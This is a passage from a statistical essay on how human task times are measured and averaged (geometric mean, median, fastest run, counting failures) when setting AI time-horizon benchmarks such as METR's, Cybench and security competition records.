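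A new set of timings could settle much of this. A reader of Witkin's article on the news site Transformer suggested that he write down how much faster he expects people from a different sample, with different incentives, to be, and have someone test the prediction. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post that suggests Claude has basically caught up with METR's human baselines, also prompted a call for better baselines. Its author notes that METR has acknowledged the baseliners' incentives were not very good.

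### Timings of security experts

Much work on AI agents still depends on estimated human times, including in cybersecurity. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to tasks such as breaking into a computer system. The human times came mainly from "first blood" times in competitions, the time until the first participant or team solved a problem. The best AI models had a 50% time horizon of six minutes. Peters later agreed that using these fast times could be a significant reason his horizons were so much shorter than METR's.

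Five months later, in *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) listed the human time estimates among the clear limitations of that work and announced an extension with Jack Payne. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks* (2026), a NorthSec talk by another of their collaborators, combined the extended work with a study of human baselines.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research company, also used METR's method and involved ten professional security experts (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). It found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the tasks that take experts about three hours. The jump from six minutes to three hours does not measure AI progress alone, because the human times behind the two figures came from different sources.

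Using ten experts is a clear improvement on using competition records, but ten is few enough to leave the overall level of the task lengths uncertain. If security experts differ in their consistent speed as much as METR's baseliners might (a log spread of 0.65), the average speed of ten of them would typically be off by a factor of about 1.2, however many tasks each completed. For a three-hour horizon, that is a range of roughly 2.5 to 3.75 hours, before counting any other source of error.

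The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long an expert would take on each task in its narrow cyber collection. If these estimates are about as precise as METR's, each could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Errors that vary from task to task would partly average out over a large collection, but a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low would not. Detecting that tendency would require timing some experts on the same tasks.

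## Geometric mean, median or arithmetic mean

The right way to summarise a set of timings as one number depends on the number's purpose, because a typical person's time and the labour cost of a task are different quantities. It also depends on how many runs there are, because with only a few, the sample median is often not the best estimate of the population median.

### Typical time and labour cost

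The median suits questions about one person, because a developer picked at random has an even chance of finishing the task within the median time. Total hours call for the arithmetic mean, the only average that gives the total when multiplied by the number of jobs. An employer who pays by the hour therefore needs the arithmetic mean, even though most people finish sooner than the mean.

For lognormal times, the arithmetic mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, or 1.36 times at METR's log spread (σ) of 0.78. Suppose a company has 100 tasks, each with a median time of one hour, and gives each to a different developer. About half of the tasks should take less than an hour, but the company should expect to pay for about 136 hours in total. That total would typically vary by about 12 hours in either direction, so a budget of 100 hours would almost certainly be too small.

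If one developer does all 100 tasks, luck on individual tasks averages out, but the developer's own speed affects every task. With the earlier split of METR's spread (0.65 between people and 0.43 within them), a developer of median speed would need about 110 hours, and one developer in six would need more than 210. The average over many developers is still 136 hours, but that no longer describes how many hours a company with one developer is likely to need.

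The mean exceeds the median in exponential distributions as well as lognormal ones. *Beyond Average* (Rummel, 2017) examined 144 tasks from product usability tests and found that most of the times were close to exponential after a short minimum. In an exponential distribution, the mean is 1.44 times the median, about a quarter of people need more than twice the median time, and an eighth need more than three times. Rummel therefore prefers to call the median a half-life rather than a midpoint, and warns that ignoring the long tail leads to serious planning errors and puts undue stress on workers.

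The geometric mean suits the question about one person only when it equals the median, and it does not suit the question about totals. The geometric mean and median are equal if the times are lognormal or, more generally, if their logarithms are symmetrically distributed. If the logarithms have a longer tail towards slow times, the geometric mean is usually above the median, as it is for the five developers in the earlier example.

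### Averaging times and averaging speeds

The geometric mean has a different advantage: it gives the same answer for times and speeds. If two people take 2 and 8 hours on a task, their speeds are 0.5 and 0.125 tasks per hour. The geometric mean of the times is 4 hours, and that of the speeds is 0.25 tasks per hour, or one task every 4 hours.

| | Average time | Average speed (tasks per hour) | Time implied by the average speed |
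|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5 hours | 0.3125 | 3.2 hours |
| Geometric mean | 4 hours | 0.25 | 4 hours |

Both arithmetic results are correct for some purpose. If each person does the task once, they work 10 hours in total, or 5 hours per task. If each instead works for 8 hours on tasks of this kind, one finishes four and the other finishes one, which is five tasks in 16 hours, or 3.2 hours per task. The geometric mean of 4 hours predicts neither total, but it is the same whether it is calculated from times or speeds.

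The choice of average matters most for comparisons. Suppose a new tool doubles one developer's time and halves another's. The ratios of new time to old are 2 and 0.5, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the tool appears to make people 25 per cent slower. Dividing the old times by the new ones gives the same two ratios in the opposite order, so the old method also appears to be 25 per cent slower. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 in both directions.

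The median has the same property if the number of runs is odd, because the person in the middle by time is also in the middle by speed. If the number is even, the median is usually the arithmetic mean of the two middle values, so times and speeds can give different results. For the two runs of 2 and 8 hours, the median time is 5 hours, but the median speed implies 3.2 hours.

### Estimating the median from a few runs

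The sample median and the geometric mean both estimate the typical person's time. Sauro's *Graph and Calculator for Confidence Intervals for Task Times* recommends the geometric mean for small samples. The logarithms of task times are roughly symmetric, so the geometric mean and the median should be nearly equal in the population, and the geometric mean varies less from one small sample to another.

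If times are lognormal, the geometric mean estimates the true median more precisely than the sample median does. On the logarithmic scale, the variance of the sample median is 1.35 times that of the geometric mean for three runs, and 1.57 times for a large number of runs. At METR's log spread, the geometric mean of three runs falls within a factor of 1.8 of the true median 80 per cent of the time, while the sample median falls within a factor of about 2.0 equally often.

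A single extreme run has little effect on the median, as in the five-person example. When such runs are common enough, this makes the median more precise than the geometric mean. If the times on each task had tails as heavy as those in the forum reanalysis of METR's data, the two would be about equally precise in large samples.

The median of two runs is the same as their arithmetic mean, so it offers no protection against outliers. METR has only two successful runs on some tasks, so always using the median would mean using the arithmetic mean for those tasks and a different average for the rest.

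Theoretical results depend on an assumed distribution, so a test on real times is more convincing. Sauro and Lewis (2010), in *Average Task Times in Usability Tests*, ran one with data from 61 usability tasks that many people had attempted. (These are unrelated to the 61 tasks in Prechelt's collection.) They drew many random samples from a large set of times (a Monte Carlo simulation) and checked how well each formula recovered the median of the whole set.

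On average, the geometric mean had 13 per cent less error and 22 per cent less bias than the sample median. Sauro and Lewis also tried three other averages, and all three did worse than the sample median. The trimmed mean drops the most extreme times, the Winsorized mean replaces them with less extreme ones, and the harmonic mean is the time implied by the average speed (3.2 hours in the example above).

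"Bias" here means that the estimates are wrong on average, not that they are usually too high. The median of three lognormal times is too high exactly as often as it is too low, but it can be too high by many more minutes than it can be too low. With METR's spread, it would average about 15 per cent above the true median, and the geometric mean would average about 11 per cent above it. The geometric mean would therefore have roughly a quarter less bias, and its typical error would be about 14 per cent smaller. Both differences are close to what Sauro and Lewis found, which suggests that real usability times are close enough to lognormal for the theory to be useful.

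Lewis and Sauro (2017) recommend the geometric mean for fewer than 25 people and the median for more. The theoretical advantage of the geometric mean grows with the number of runs, but the theory assumes perfectly lognormal times. If the logarithms are slightly lopsided, the geometric mean approaches a value somewhat different from the median as the sample grows. This difference stays the same size while random error shrinks, so it eventually becomes the larger of the two.

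One can estimate how large the gap must be. In large samples, the median and the geometric mean have equal squared error when

(gap in logarithms)² = 0.57σ² / n

With σ = 0.78 and 25 people, the gap is 0.118, so the geometric mean would be about 12 per cent away from the median. For three people, the factor 0.57 becomes 0.35, and the gap would have to be about 30 per cent. So for METR's small samples, the geometric mean estimates the true median better than the sample median does, unless the logarithms are very skewed.

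An example from Lewis and Sauro shows why the sample median is unstable. Ten people took 94, 95, 96, 113, 121, 132, 190, 193, 255 and 298 seconds. The median is about 127 seconds, the geometric mean 146 and the arithmetic mean 159. The median is the midpoint of the fifth and sixth times, and the seventh is much longer than both. If the person who took 132 seconds had taken 190, the median would have risen by 29 seconds and the geometric mean by only 5. Lewis and Sauro's 95 per cent confidence interval for the typical time, calculated from the logarithms, runs from 108 to 198 seconds. With ten people, the uncertainty is much larger than the differences between the three averages.

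Someone who wants the labour cost has a similar choice. The arithmetic mean of a few runs is right on average, but most small samples contain none of the rare, very slow runs that raise the true mean. Multiplying the geometric mean by 1.36 gives a steadier estimate because it uses the spread from all tasks rather than the spread among three people. However, it depends on the assumption that times are lognormal with the same spread on every task.

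### METR's reasons

METR justifies its choice of the geometric mean by a different standard, how well task length predicts whether AI models succeed. Kwa and colleagues write that the geometric mean predicts success better than the arithmetic mean because baseline times are roughly lognormal. They do not report how much better, or how the median compares.

The geometric mean can predict success better than the arithmetic mean only because METR has few runs or because the log spread differs between tasks. If the spread were the same for every task and METR had unlimited runs, the arithmetic mean would be 1.36 times the geometric mean on every task. Switching to it would multiply every 50% time horizon by 1.36 and leave the predictions equally accurate.

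With few runs, the arithmetic mean is slightly noisier than the geometric mean. For two lognormal runs with METR's spread, the logarithm of the arithmetic mean has about 10 per cent more variance than the logarithm of the geometric mean. Occasional extreme runs would increase the difference. METR's stated reason is therefore plausible, but if run times are simply lognormal, the geometric mean would not predict much better.

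The geometric mean also suits METR's use of task lengths. The formula for an agent's chance of success uses the logarithm of the task length, log t, so the error in log t is the one that matters. The average of a few log times is an unbiased estimate of the population's average log time, whatever the shape of the distribution, so the 11 per cent upward bias in minutes disappears on the log scale.

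Switching to the arithmetic mean would raise METR's averages by about 25 per cent, according to one of the study's main authors, Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026. This is less than the theoretical 36 per cent because METR would be comparing two averages of the same small sample. With one run, they are identical. With more runs, each logarithm still lies closer to the sample's own average than to the population's, which reduces the variance by a factor of 1 − 1/n. For lognormal times, the ratio of the arithmetic to the geometric mean is therefore on average

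e^((σ²/2)(1 − 1/n))

| Successful runs | Arithmetic mean above geometric mean, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 10 | 31% |
| Very many | 36% |

The HCAST tasks with successful baselines average a little under four each, and for that number the formula gives 25 per cent, the same as Kwa's figure. The match is partly luck, because the runs are not evenly distributed over the tasks. Still, Kwa's figure is consistent with a log spread of 0.78 and would rise if METR collected more baselines.

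The horizons of the strongest models would probably rise by less than 25 per cent. Most of the longest tasks have estimated lengths, and the RE-Bench tasks have a fixed length of eight hours, so a new way of averaging baselines would not change those lengths. Even a 25 per cent rise would be small compared with the other uncertainty. When Kwa wrote, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A 25 per cent rise would make it about 6 hours.

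### Counting the people who fail

All of these averages use only successful runs. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates task lengths, especially for longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* introduced a revised task length that accounts for failures. It is the expected total time if randomly chosen people attempt the task one after another until someone succeeds.

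If a fraction p of people succeed, there are on average (1 − p)/p failures before the first success. The expected total is therefore

average time of a success + ((1 − p)/p) × average time of a failure

Suppose successful people take an hour on average and half of all people fail. The revised length is two hours if failures also take an hour, and an hour and a quarter if people who fail give up after 15 minutes. When failures take as long as successes, the formula reduces to the average time divided by the success rate, p. METR used this simpler formula for OSWorld, a set of tasks in which agents operate a computer's graphical interface. People completed 72 per cent of the tasks, so the correction raised the task lengths by 38 per cent.

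The correction can be much larger. METR also applied it to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using estimated success rates that fall from 98 per cent on the first question to 10 per cent on the last. Dividing by the success rate multiplies the time for the last question by ten.

The revised definition adds up everyone's hours, so it measures labour cost rather than a typical person's time and strictly requires arithmetic means. For METR's tasks, with a success rate of 62 per cent and failed runs as long as successful ones, the cost per success would be 1.36/0.62, or about 2.2 times the geometric mean of the successful runs. A company that hired people at random for a task listed at one hour would therefore pay for more than two hours of work per success.

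METR does not apply the revision to its own tasks, because it considers many of its baseliners' failures irrelevant to AI models. It accepts that this may make its horizons too short compared with those in other domains.

Dividing by the success rate can also be used to estimate a median. Rummel wanted to know when half of all participants, including those who failed, would have solved a task. He assumed that people who failed would have needed at least as long as the slowest successful person. For tasks that more than 60 per cent of people completed, dividing the geometric mean of the successful times by the success rate came within about 10 per cent of the result from a full statistical model. The agreement quickly got worse at lower success rates, so the shortcut is unsuitable for many of METR's long tasks.

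How well the assumption fits METR's data depends on why its baseliners failed. If 62 per cent succeed and everyone who fails would have been slower, the median for all baseliners is the time by which about 81 per cent of the successful ones have finished. With a log spread of 0.78, this is about twice the geometric mean of the successful runs. But if people gave up for reasons unrelated to their speed, the successful runs are a fair sample and their median needs no correction. How failures are treated could therefore change a task length by up to a factor of two, while the choice between the arithmetic and geometric means changes it by about a quarter.

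## The fastest run as a task's time

Using the fastest run mostly avoids the problem of counting people who fail, because someone who gave up after five hours would not have beaten a colleague who finished in one. It also excludes breaks and timers left running, as long as one quick person had neither. Security competitions routinely record the fastest run, and several studies of AI agents use it as the human time for a task. But the fastest run gets shorter as more people try the same task.

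### The argument from computer programs

The argument for using the fastest run is that a task needs a certain amount of time, which interruptions, misread instructions and dead ends can add to but never reduce. If enough people try the task, at least one should avoid most of these delays, so the shortest time should be closest to what the task needs.

This reasoning works well for computer programs. Programmers who time a piece of code often run it many times and keep the shortest result. Given the same input, the processor does essentially the same work in every run, and most of the extra time comes from other programs using the machine at the same time. The average therefore depends on how busy the computer was, but the minimum soon settles near a lower limit.

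However, two developers with the same task do different work. They try different methods, and the time they need depends on what they already know. Someone who knew the whole solution would only have to type it in. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 40 security tasks for AI agents, includes a script for each task that carries out as much of the solution as possible and prints the answer. The first human team to solve one of these tasks took almost 25 hours, and presumably spent most of that time working out what such a script should do. Ruling out approaches that fail is therefore a large part of the task itself.

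### Luck, prior knowledge and shortcuts

Suppose a task has four plausible approaches and only one works. One person in four will try the right one first and skip the search. Among ten people, the chance that at least one will do so is 94 per cent. The fastest run then shows how long the task takes after a lucky guess, although three quarters of people have to search.

Prior knowledge has a similar effect. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) asked the human teams that had kept pace with AI agents in a competition why they were so fast. The teams said it was because they had competed for a long time and already knew the standard techniques for such problems.

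The fastest person may also have found a way around part of the task. On the training platform Hack The Box, competitors break into computers prepared for the purpose, usually gaining an ordinary user's access first and full control later. Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026) analyses the first solves of 423 such machines. On 37 of them, someone gained full control before anyone gained user access, or at the same time. The paper attributes this to a competitor bypassing the first step or finding a single route to full control. On about one machine in eleven, the record time may therefore be for a shorter task than the intended one.

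In ordinary software work, people can also save time by handing in poorer solutions, as Prechelt warned. One careless run has a limited effect on an average of ten, but it can easily be the fastest. Security competitions largely avoid this problem because an answer is either right or wrong.

### How the fastest run depends on group size

Like the slowest/fastest ratio, the fastest run depends on how many people take part. For lognormal times, its typical size is

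fastest run / median ≈ e^(−σ × m)

where σ is the log spread and m is how far the smallest of n normally distributed values lies below the middle on average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two people, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for 1,000.

| People who try | Fastest run / median, σ = 0.78 | Fastest run if the median is 60 minutes, σ = 0.78 | Fastest run / median, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 39 minutes | 0.75 |
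| 3 | 0.52 | 31 minutes | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 24 minutes | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 18 minutes | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 8 minutes | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 5 minutes | 0.20 |

The ratio keeps falling as the group grows because a lognormal distribution has no minimum above zero. Real tasks take some minimum time, if only to read the instructions, so the figures for the largest groups are probably too low for short tasks.

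Fastest runs from groups of different sizes are not comparable. If 100 people try a task with a median of 60 minutes and three people try one with a median of 30, the fastest runs will typically be about 8 and 16 minutes, so the easier task will look about twice as long. If fewer people try harder tasks, fastest runs will exaggerate the gap between easy and hard tasks.

A record time is partly luck. If 30 per cent of METR's variance comes from differences between one person's own runs, the fastest of 100 people, who took about 0.14 of the median time, would typically need about 0.25 of the median on the next task. The fastest time is also unstable. On a logarithmic scale, the fastest of ten runs varies from group to group about as much as the geometric mean of three runs.

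Using a fixed quantile instead of the fastest run would remove most of the dependence on group size. With a log spread of 0.78, the 25% quantile is about 0.59 of the median whether 20 people try or 2,000. It also keeps much of the fastest run's advantage in handling failed attempts, because only a quarter of the group has to finish if the people who fail would have been slower than those who succeed. But estimating it requires many recorded times per task, and METR has too few.

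When only the fastest time is available, dividing it by the ratio in the table gives an estimate of the median. A fastest run of 8.5 minutes among 100 people would imply a median of about 60 minutes if the log spread is 0.78, but only about 30 minutes if it is 0.5. The correction requires knowing both the spread and the number of people who tried, including those who failed.

The spread in security competitions seems to vary this much. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports individual times on five competition tasks, with standard deviations between 0.53 and 1.35 times the mean. If the times are lognormal, their log spreads range from about 0.5 to 1.0. On one of the tasks, beginners took three hours on average and experts took 37 minutes. In such a mixed group, the fastest run provides little information about anyone but the experts.

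For some purposes, the fastest time among many people is the right figure. A company facing 1,000 attackers needs to know how soon the first will get in. If the median attacker needs an hour, the table suggests that the fastest may need only five minutes.

### What the clock covers in Cybench

Zhang and colleagues took their 40 tasks from "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams exploit security flaws to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. In one task, a website requires a password and several one-time codes. The password is in the files that competitors receive, and a programming error lets them submit the value "true" instead of the codes.

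Cybench rates each task by its first solve time, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes. Zhang and colleagues prefer this measure to the points that other benchmarks use, because organisers set points before anyone has tried the task. Competitors have a strong reason to hurry, since the first team to solve a task gets extra points, prizes or prestige. METR similarly pays its fastest baseliner a bonus.

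However, the clock starts when the organisers release a task, even if a team opens it later. Zhang and colleagues also had to reconstruct the times differently for each competition.

| Competition | Tasks | Teams | How Zhang and colleagues obtained the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox | 17 | 4,493 | Earliest solve among the eight teams that solved everything, counted from the start of the competition |
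| SekaiCTF | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcement of the first solve, minus the task's release time |
| Glacier | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcement of the first solve, counted from the start |
| HKCert | 2 | over 500 | Estimated from organisers' messages |

The HackTheBox times may be too long, because a team outside the eight could have solved a task earlier. For one HKCert task, the organisers announced 4 hours 52 minutes into the competition that four teams had solved it. The organisers had released a second batch of tasks after four hours, and Zhang and colleagues assumed this task was in that batch because it was labelled easy, so they listed its time as 52 minutes. If it was in the first batch, the listed time could be four hours too short.

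Teams and the order of tasks distort the times further. Suppose four tasks each take one person an hour. Someone who works through them alone will finish them after one, two, three and four hours, so the last task seems to take four times as long as the first. A team of four can do one task each and finish them all in an hour. If all four work on the same task instead, they may solve it in 20 minutes, although that takes 80 minutes of labour. So a first solve time can be longer than any one person would need for the task, because the team started it late, or shorter, because several people shared the work.

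AI agents in these competitions show both effects. Anthropic reports that a researcher entered its model Claude in one competition 32 minutes after the start, which lowered Claude's final rank. Several copies of Claude then worked on different tasks at once. The competition clock included the 32-minute delay but did not add up the time each copy spent working.

With hundreds of teams, someone will probably start almost any task right away, so late starts should matter most for hard tasks that few teams attempt first. The team counts don't show how many teams attempt a given task first. Petrov and Volkov report that 8,129 human teams registered for the 2025 edition of the HackTheBox competition that Cybench draws on, but only 3,994 solved any task. Without knowing how many teams tried each task, nobody can apply the correction for group size properly.

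### Which tasks the models of 2024 solved

Despite these problems, first solve times tracked which tasks AI models could solve in 2024. Zhang and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt at each task, with at most 15 steps. Between them, the models solved 8 of the 11 tasks with first solve times of up to 11 minutes and none of the 29 with longer times. Eight tasks chosen at random from the 40 would all be among the 11 shortest about once in 470,000 draws.

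Within the shorter group, the times were much less useful for predicting which tasks the models would solve. All eight models solved a task listed at 9 minutes, but none solved another listed at 4 minutes. Zhang and colleagues write that most attempts on tasks of up to 11 minutes succeeded, but their detailed results show 31 successes in 88 attempts, or 35 per cent. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved more than half of these tasks.

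The 11-minute boundary also depended on how the models were run. Zhang and colleagues point to a joint test by the American and British AI safety institutes, in which a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, allowed 100 steps, solved a task listed at 75 minutes. Peters notes that by November 2025 Anthropic was reporting that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82 per cent of its Cybench subset on the first attempt.

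The leaderboard on the Cybench website still lists the longest first solve time among the tasks each model has solved. This combines two extremes, the fastest team on each task and the model's longest solved task. If a task's time is long only because the teams got to it late, one success on it can make a model look much stronger.

### Competition times since Cybench

For the study that gave a six-minute horizon, Peters kept almost all of Cybench's first solve times and used Cybench tasks as reference points to estimate times for two other competition collections. If the fastest teams' times understate how long the Cybench tasks take, the estimates for the other two collections are probably too short as well.

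Two months earlier, Petrov and Volkov of the research organisation Palisade had estimated a horizon of about one hour. They followed Hack The Box's method, which takes the median participant's time between first opening a task and submitting the flag. This excludes the delay before a team starts, but not later breaks or work on other tasks. A tenfold gap is about what we would expect between the median and the fastest of a few hundred people if their times had the spread METR found. But the two studies also used different tasks and agents, so the choice of summary may explain only part of the gap.

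It is also unclear whose median the hour represents. Petrov and Volkov describe it as the effort of a median participant, but they label the corresponding graph as using the top 1 per cent of human teams. They recalculated the horizon for different shares of top teams and found that it stayed within the same order of magnitude, though it could still differ several-fold. Choosing experts by their rank in the whole competition is still better than using the first solve, because a team must do well on many tasks to rank highly, so luck on one task matters much less.

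*CAI* (2025), which introduces a security agent, still compares AI with the fastest person on each task, and adds up these times by category. The total can be shorter than any one person's. In the earlier example of three developers and three tasks, the fastest times are 60, 30 and 100 minutes, or 190 in total, but the fastest developer overall needed 250 minutes.

Two studies do not use competition times. *Think Fast* (2026) uses timings from Lyptus's ten experts for 36 short command-line tasks, and takes the geometric mean when a task has several. *BRIDGE* (2026) has a language model estimate how long an experienced researcher would need on Cybench tasks. The model is told that such tasks often have time-consuming "rabbit holes". Both studies therefore aim for a typical expert's time, including dead ends.

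Recent first solves may come from AI agents. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that *CAI*'s agent was the first to solve one task in a 2025 competition, four minutes ahead of a human team. People may also use AI without saying so. Security Boulevard found that the time to the first full break-in on Hack The Box fell by about 16 per cent a year between 2017 and 2025. The median for easy machines fell from 55 minutes before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 29 minutes afterwards.

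Security Boulevard considers AI the best explanation for the recent fall, but acknowledges that the data cannot show how anyone solved a machine. It argues that more competitors would have shortened times equally at all difficulty levels, whereas the largest fall, 67 per cent, was on the hardest machines. But more competitors would shorten times equally only if people's times varied equally at every level. Going from 100 to 1,000 competitors would shorten the fastest run by 44 per cent with a log spread of 0.78, and by 67 per cent with one of 1.5. The falls at the other three levels, from easy to hard, were 47, 32 and 27 per cent, so the fall does not increase steadily with difficulty. More competitors could explain much of the change, and the two causes are hard to separate without records of how many people tried each machine and who used AI.

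## What a human time says about a task's difficulty

The fastest run and the various averages can put the same tasks in different orders. This matters to anyone who treats a human time as a measure of difficulty, which takes four assumptions:

1. A harder task takes a given person longer.
2. People agree on which tasks take longer.
3. The summary of their times keeps the tasks in that order.
4. What takes people a long time is also hard for the person or AI agent being rated.

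METR needs all four of these because it uses human times to rate AI agents, but a manager planning a schedule, who only wants to know how long the work will take, needs none of them.

### Time demanded and chance of success

A task can be hard because it takes a long time or because many people fail at it, and a time that comes only from successful attempts measures just the first kind of difficulty. Copying 300 paper invoices into a spreadsheet might take five hours, and nearly everyone who starts will finish. A logic puzzle might take ten minutes for the one person in five who sees the trick, while the others never solve it. Judged by these times, the invoices are 30 times as hard as the puzzle, even though far more people fail the puzzle.

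Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, worried that timing only the people who succeed at a task compresses the range of difficulty. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving an easy differential equation if one knows how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. David Rein of METR replied that METR wants to leave expertise out, because other benchmarks already rank problems by how few people can solve them. By that standard the models of 2025 looked very capable, since they could solve Olympiad mathematics, yet they often failed at chores slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein hopes that time is closer to the number of actions a task requires, though he calls this speculative.

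METR's own tasks don't neatly separate the need for expertise from the need for many actions. Rein mentions one that asks for two inputs that produce the same output under a modified version of MD5, an old hashing algorithm. He describes it as needing expertise more than a long series of actions. Someone who knows the published attacks can start adapting one right away, while someone who doesn't may never finish.

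One way to combine time with the chance of success is to add the time spent by people who fail, as METR's revised task length does. The puzzle has four failures for every success. If people who fail give up after an hour, each success takes 10 + 4 × 60 = 250 minutes in total, slightly less than the invoices. If they try for two hours, the total is 490 minutes, and the puzzle becomes the longer task. The ranking therefore depends on how long people try before giving up, which has little to do with the puzzle itself.

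Dividing times by success rates can also change the spacing between tasks. METR assumed that the last AIME mathematics question takes five times as long as the first. With the correction, it takes 49 times as long. These figures are a researcher's estimates, not measured times, but they show how much difficulty could be missed by timing only successful attempts.

People fail more often on METR's longer software tasks, so ranking the tasks by time mostly gives the same order as ranking them by chance of success. Kwa and colleagues fitted their success curve to the baseliners' results and found a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure too low, since many people gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. Even so, ranking these tasks by time is more defensible than ranking a mixture of invoices and puzzles that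 way.

Estimates of how long a task takes people may unintentionally also reflect how likely people are to succeed at it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study based on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, uses a language model to estimate how long people would need for a task. On 1,000 problems from the competition site Codeforces, the estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and 0.69 with the site's difficulty score, which reflects how strong a contestant has to be to solve the problem. The estimates therefore track the chance of success at least as well as they track speed.

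### Two tasks with the same median

Suppose the same three people do two tasks, A and B.

| Minutes | Task A | Task B | Which looks harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual times | 50, 60, 72 | 20, 60, 240 | |
| Median | 60 | 60 | Neither |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 66 | B, slightly |
| Arithmetic mean | 61 | 107 | B, by far |
| Fastest run | 50 | 20 | A, by far |

These people disagree on which task takes longer, whoever recorded which times. The person who took 20 minutes on B took at least 50 on A, and the person who took 240 minutes on B took at most 72 on A. Because they share no order that a summary could preserve, each summary settles the disagreement differently.

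The median measures difficulty for the middle person, who needs an hour for either task, so A and B tie. The geometric mean takes everyone's time into account and compares times by ratio. On B, the slowest person took four times as long as the middle person, and the fastest took a third as long. The factor of four outweighs the factor of three, so B's geometric mean is 10 per cent higher than A's.

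The arithmetic mean reflects the group's total time. The three people spend a total of 182 minutes on A and 320 on B, so B is much harder for an employer who pays for all of them. The fastest run reflects the quickest method anyone found. If B has a shortcut, B is the easier task for someone who knows the shortcut.

Ranking the tasks by how many people finish before a deadline gives different results for different deadlines. Within 30 minutes, one person finishes B and nobody finishes A. Within 90 minutes, all three finish A but only two finish B. A time limit can also reverse the order of the geometric means. If everyone has to stop after three hours, the slowest attempt at B becomes a failure, and METR's rule counts only the other two, which took 20 and 60 minutes. Their geometric mean is 35 minutes, which makes B look much easier than A because it leaves out the person who didn't finish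 in time.

The closer two tasks are in typical length, the more often someone will take longer on the shorter one. If one person's times vary from task to task with a log spread of 0.43, as in the earlier split of METR's variation, that person will take longer on a typical one-hour task than on a typical two-hour task about one time in eight, and longer than on a typical four-hour task about one time in 90. If a different person does each task, the figures are about one in four and one in ten.

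All of these summaries would rank tasks identically if times on every task were lognormal with the same log spread and the groups were of equal size. They rank A and B differently because A has a log spread of 0.18 and B has one of 1.25. This is a good reason to report the spread next to the average. If the average is an hour and the spread is 0.18, nearly everyone takes about an hour. If the spread is 1.25, the task probably depends on an idea or a piece of knowledge that only some people have, and the average is a poor guide to how long the next person will need.

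Three runs are too few to establish that B is more variable. Even if the two tasks had the same log spread, samples of three would differ this much in about one in 24 pairs of tasks. Publishing all the individual times and the number of people who failed would help, because readers could then pool similar tasks.

### Are long tasks hard for AI models?

METR's evidence that tasks which take humans longer are also harder for AI comes from 170 tasks and models released between 2019 and 2025. Kwa and colleagues averaged the models' success rates on each task and compared these averages with the logarithm of the human time. Human time explained about 80 per cent of the variation in average success rates (the paper gives an R² of 0.83 in one place and about 0.80 in another).

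Human time is strongly related to how hard a task is for models, in large part because the tasks range from about a second to 30 hours. An R² of 0.8 means that, of two tasks picked at random, the longer one is also harder for models about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, assuming roughly normal distributions. In a forum commenter's analysis of HCAST tasks alone, human time explained 48 per cent of the variation, which lowers the 85 per cent figure to about 74.

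The same analysis found that leaving out the HCAST tasks with estimated times lowered the figure from 48 per cent to 41, even though estimates are less precise than timings. Many of the estimated tasks are long, so removing them narrows the range of times. The researchers may also have partly judged difficulty when they estimated times.

More accurate timings would leave most of the scatter. If HCAST lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between one minute and 30 hours, the error in a single baseline would account for only about 13 per cent of the variation in listed lengths. Correcting for an error of that size would raise the 48 per cent to about 55 per cent.

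Much of the rest seems to be a real difference between what is hard for people and what is hard for models. Kwa and colleagues write that tasks of the same human length vary widely in difficulty for models, and that different models tend to do badly on the same ones. Two of the tasks that are hardest for models given their human length involve guessing a hidden function when each test of a guess is costly.

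METR also counted how many of 16 "messy" features each task had, such as a limited resource or a changing environment. Each extra feature lowered the models' average success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to the rate predicted from task length. The number of messy features explained about a quarter of the variation in success that task length did not. This probably overstates the importance of messiness, because METR chose features it expected to trouble the models of the time.

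Weaknesses of this kind may not last. Barry reports in his note for METR that Claude Opus 4.5 failed one of the hidden-function tasks in every run, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 83 per cent of its runs. He calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how difficult a task is for models.

Tasks that take people the same time can differ in difficulty for an agent, and this also affects what a time horizon means. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours might succeed half the time on every two-hour task, or always succeed on half of them and never on the others. An informal forum analysis estimated a recent Claude model's 80% horizon at about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length. METR's figure for the same model, which covers both easy and hard tasks, was 42 minutes.

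*BRIDGE* inferred each task's difficulty only from which models solved it, then compared that difficulty with human times. On METR's tasks, the inferred difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). The relationship therefore does not depend on averaging the models' success rates. But *BRIDGE* used the same tasks and human times as Kwa and colleagues, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

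### Where the relationship weakens

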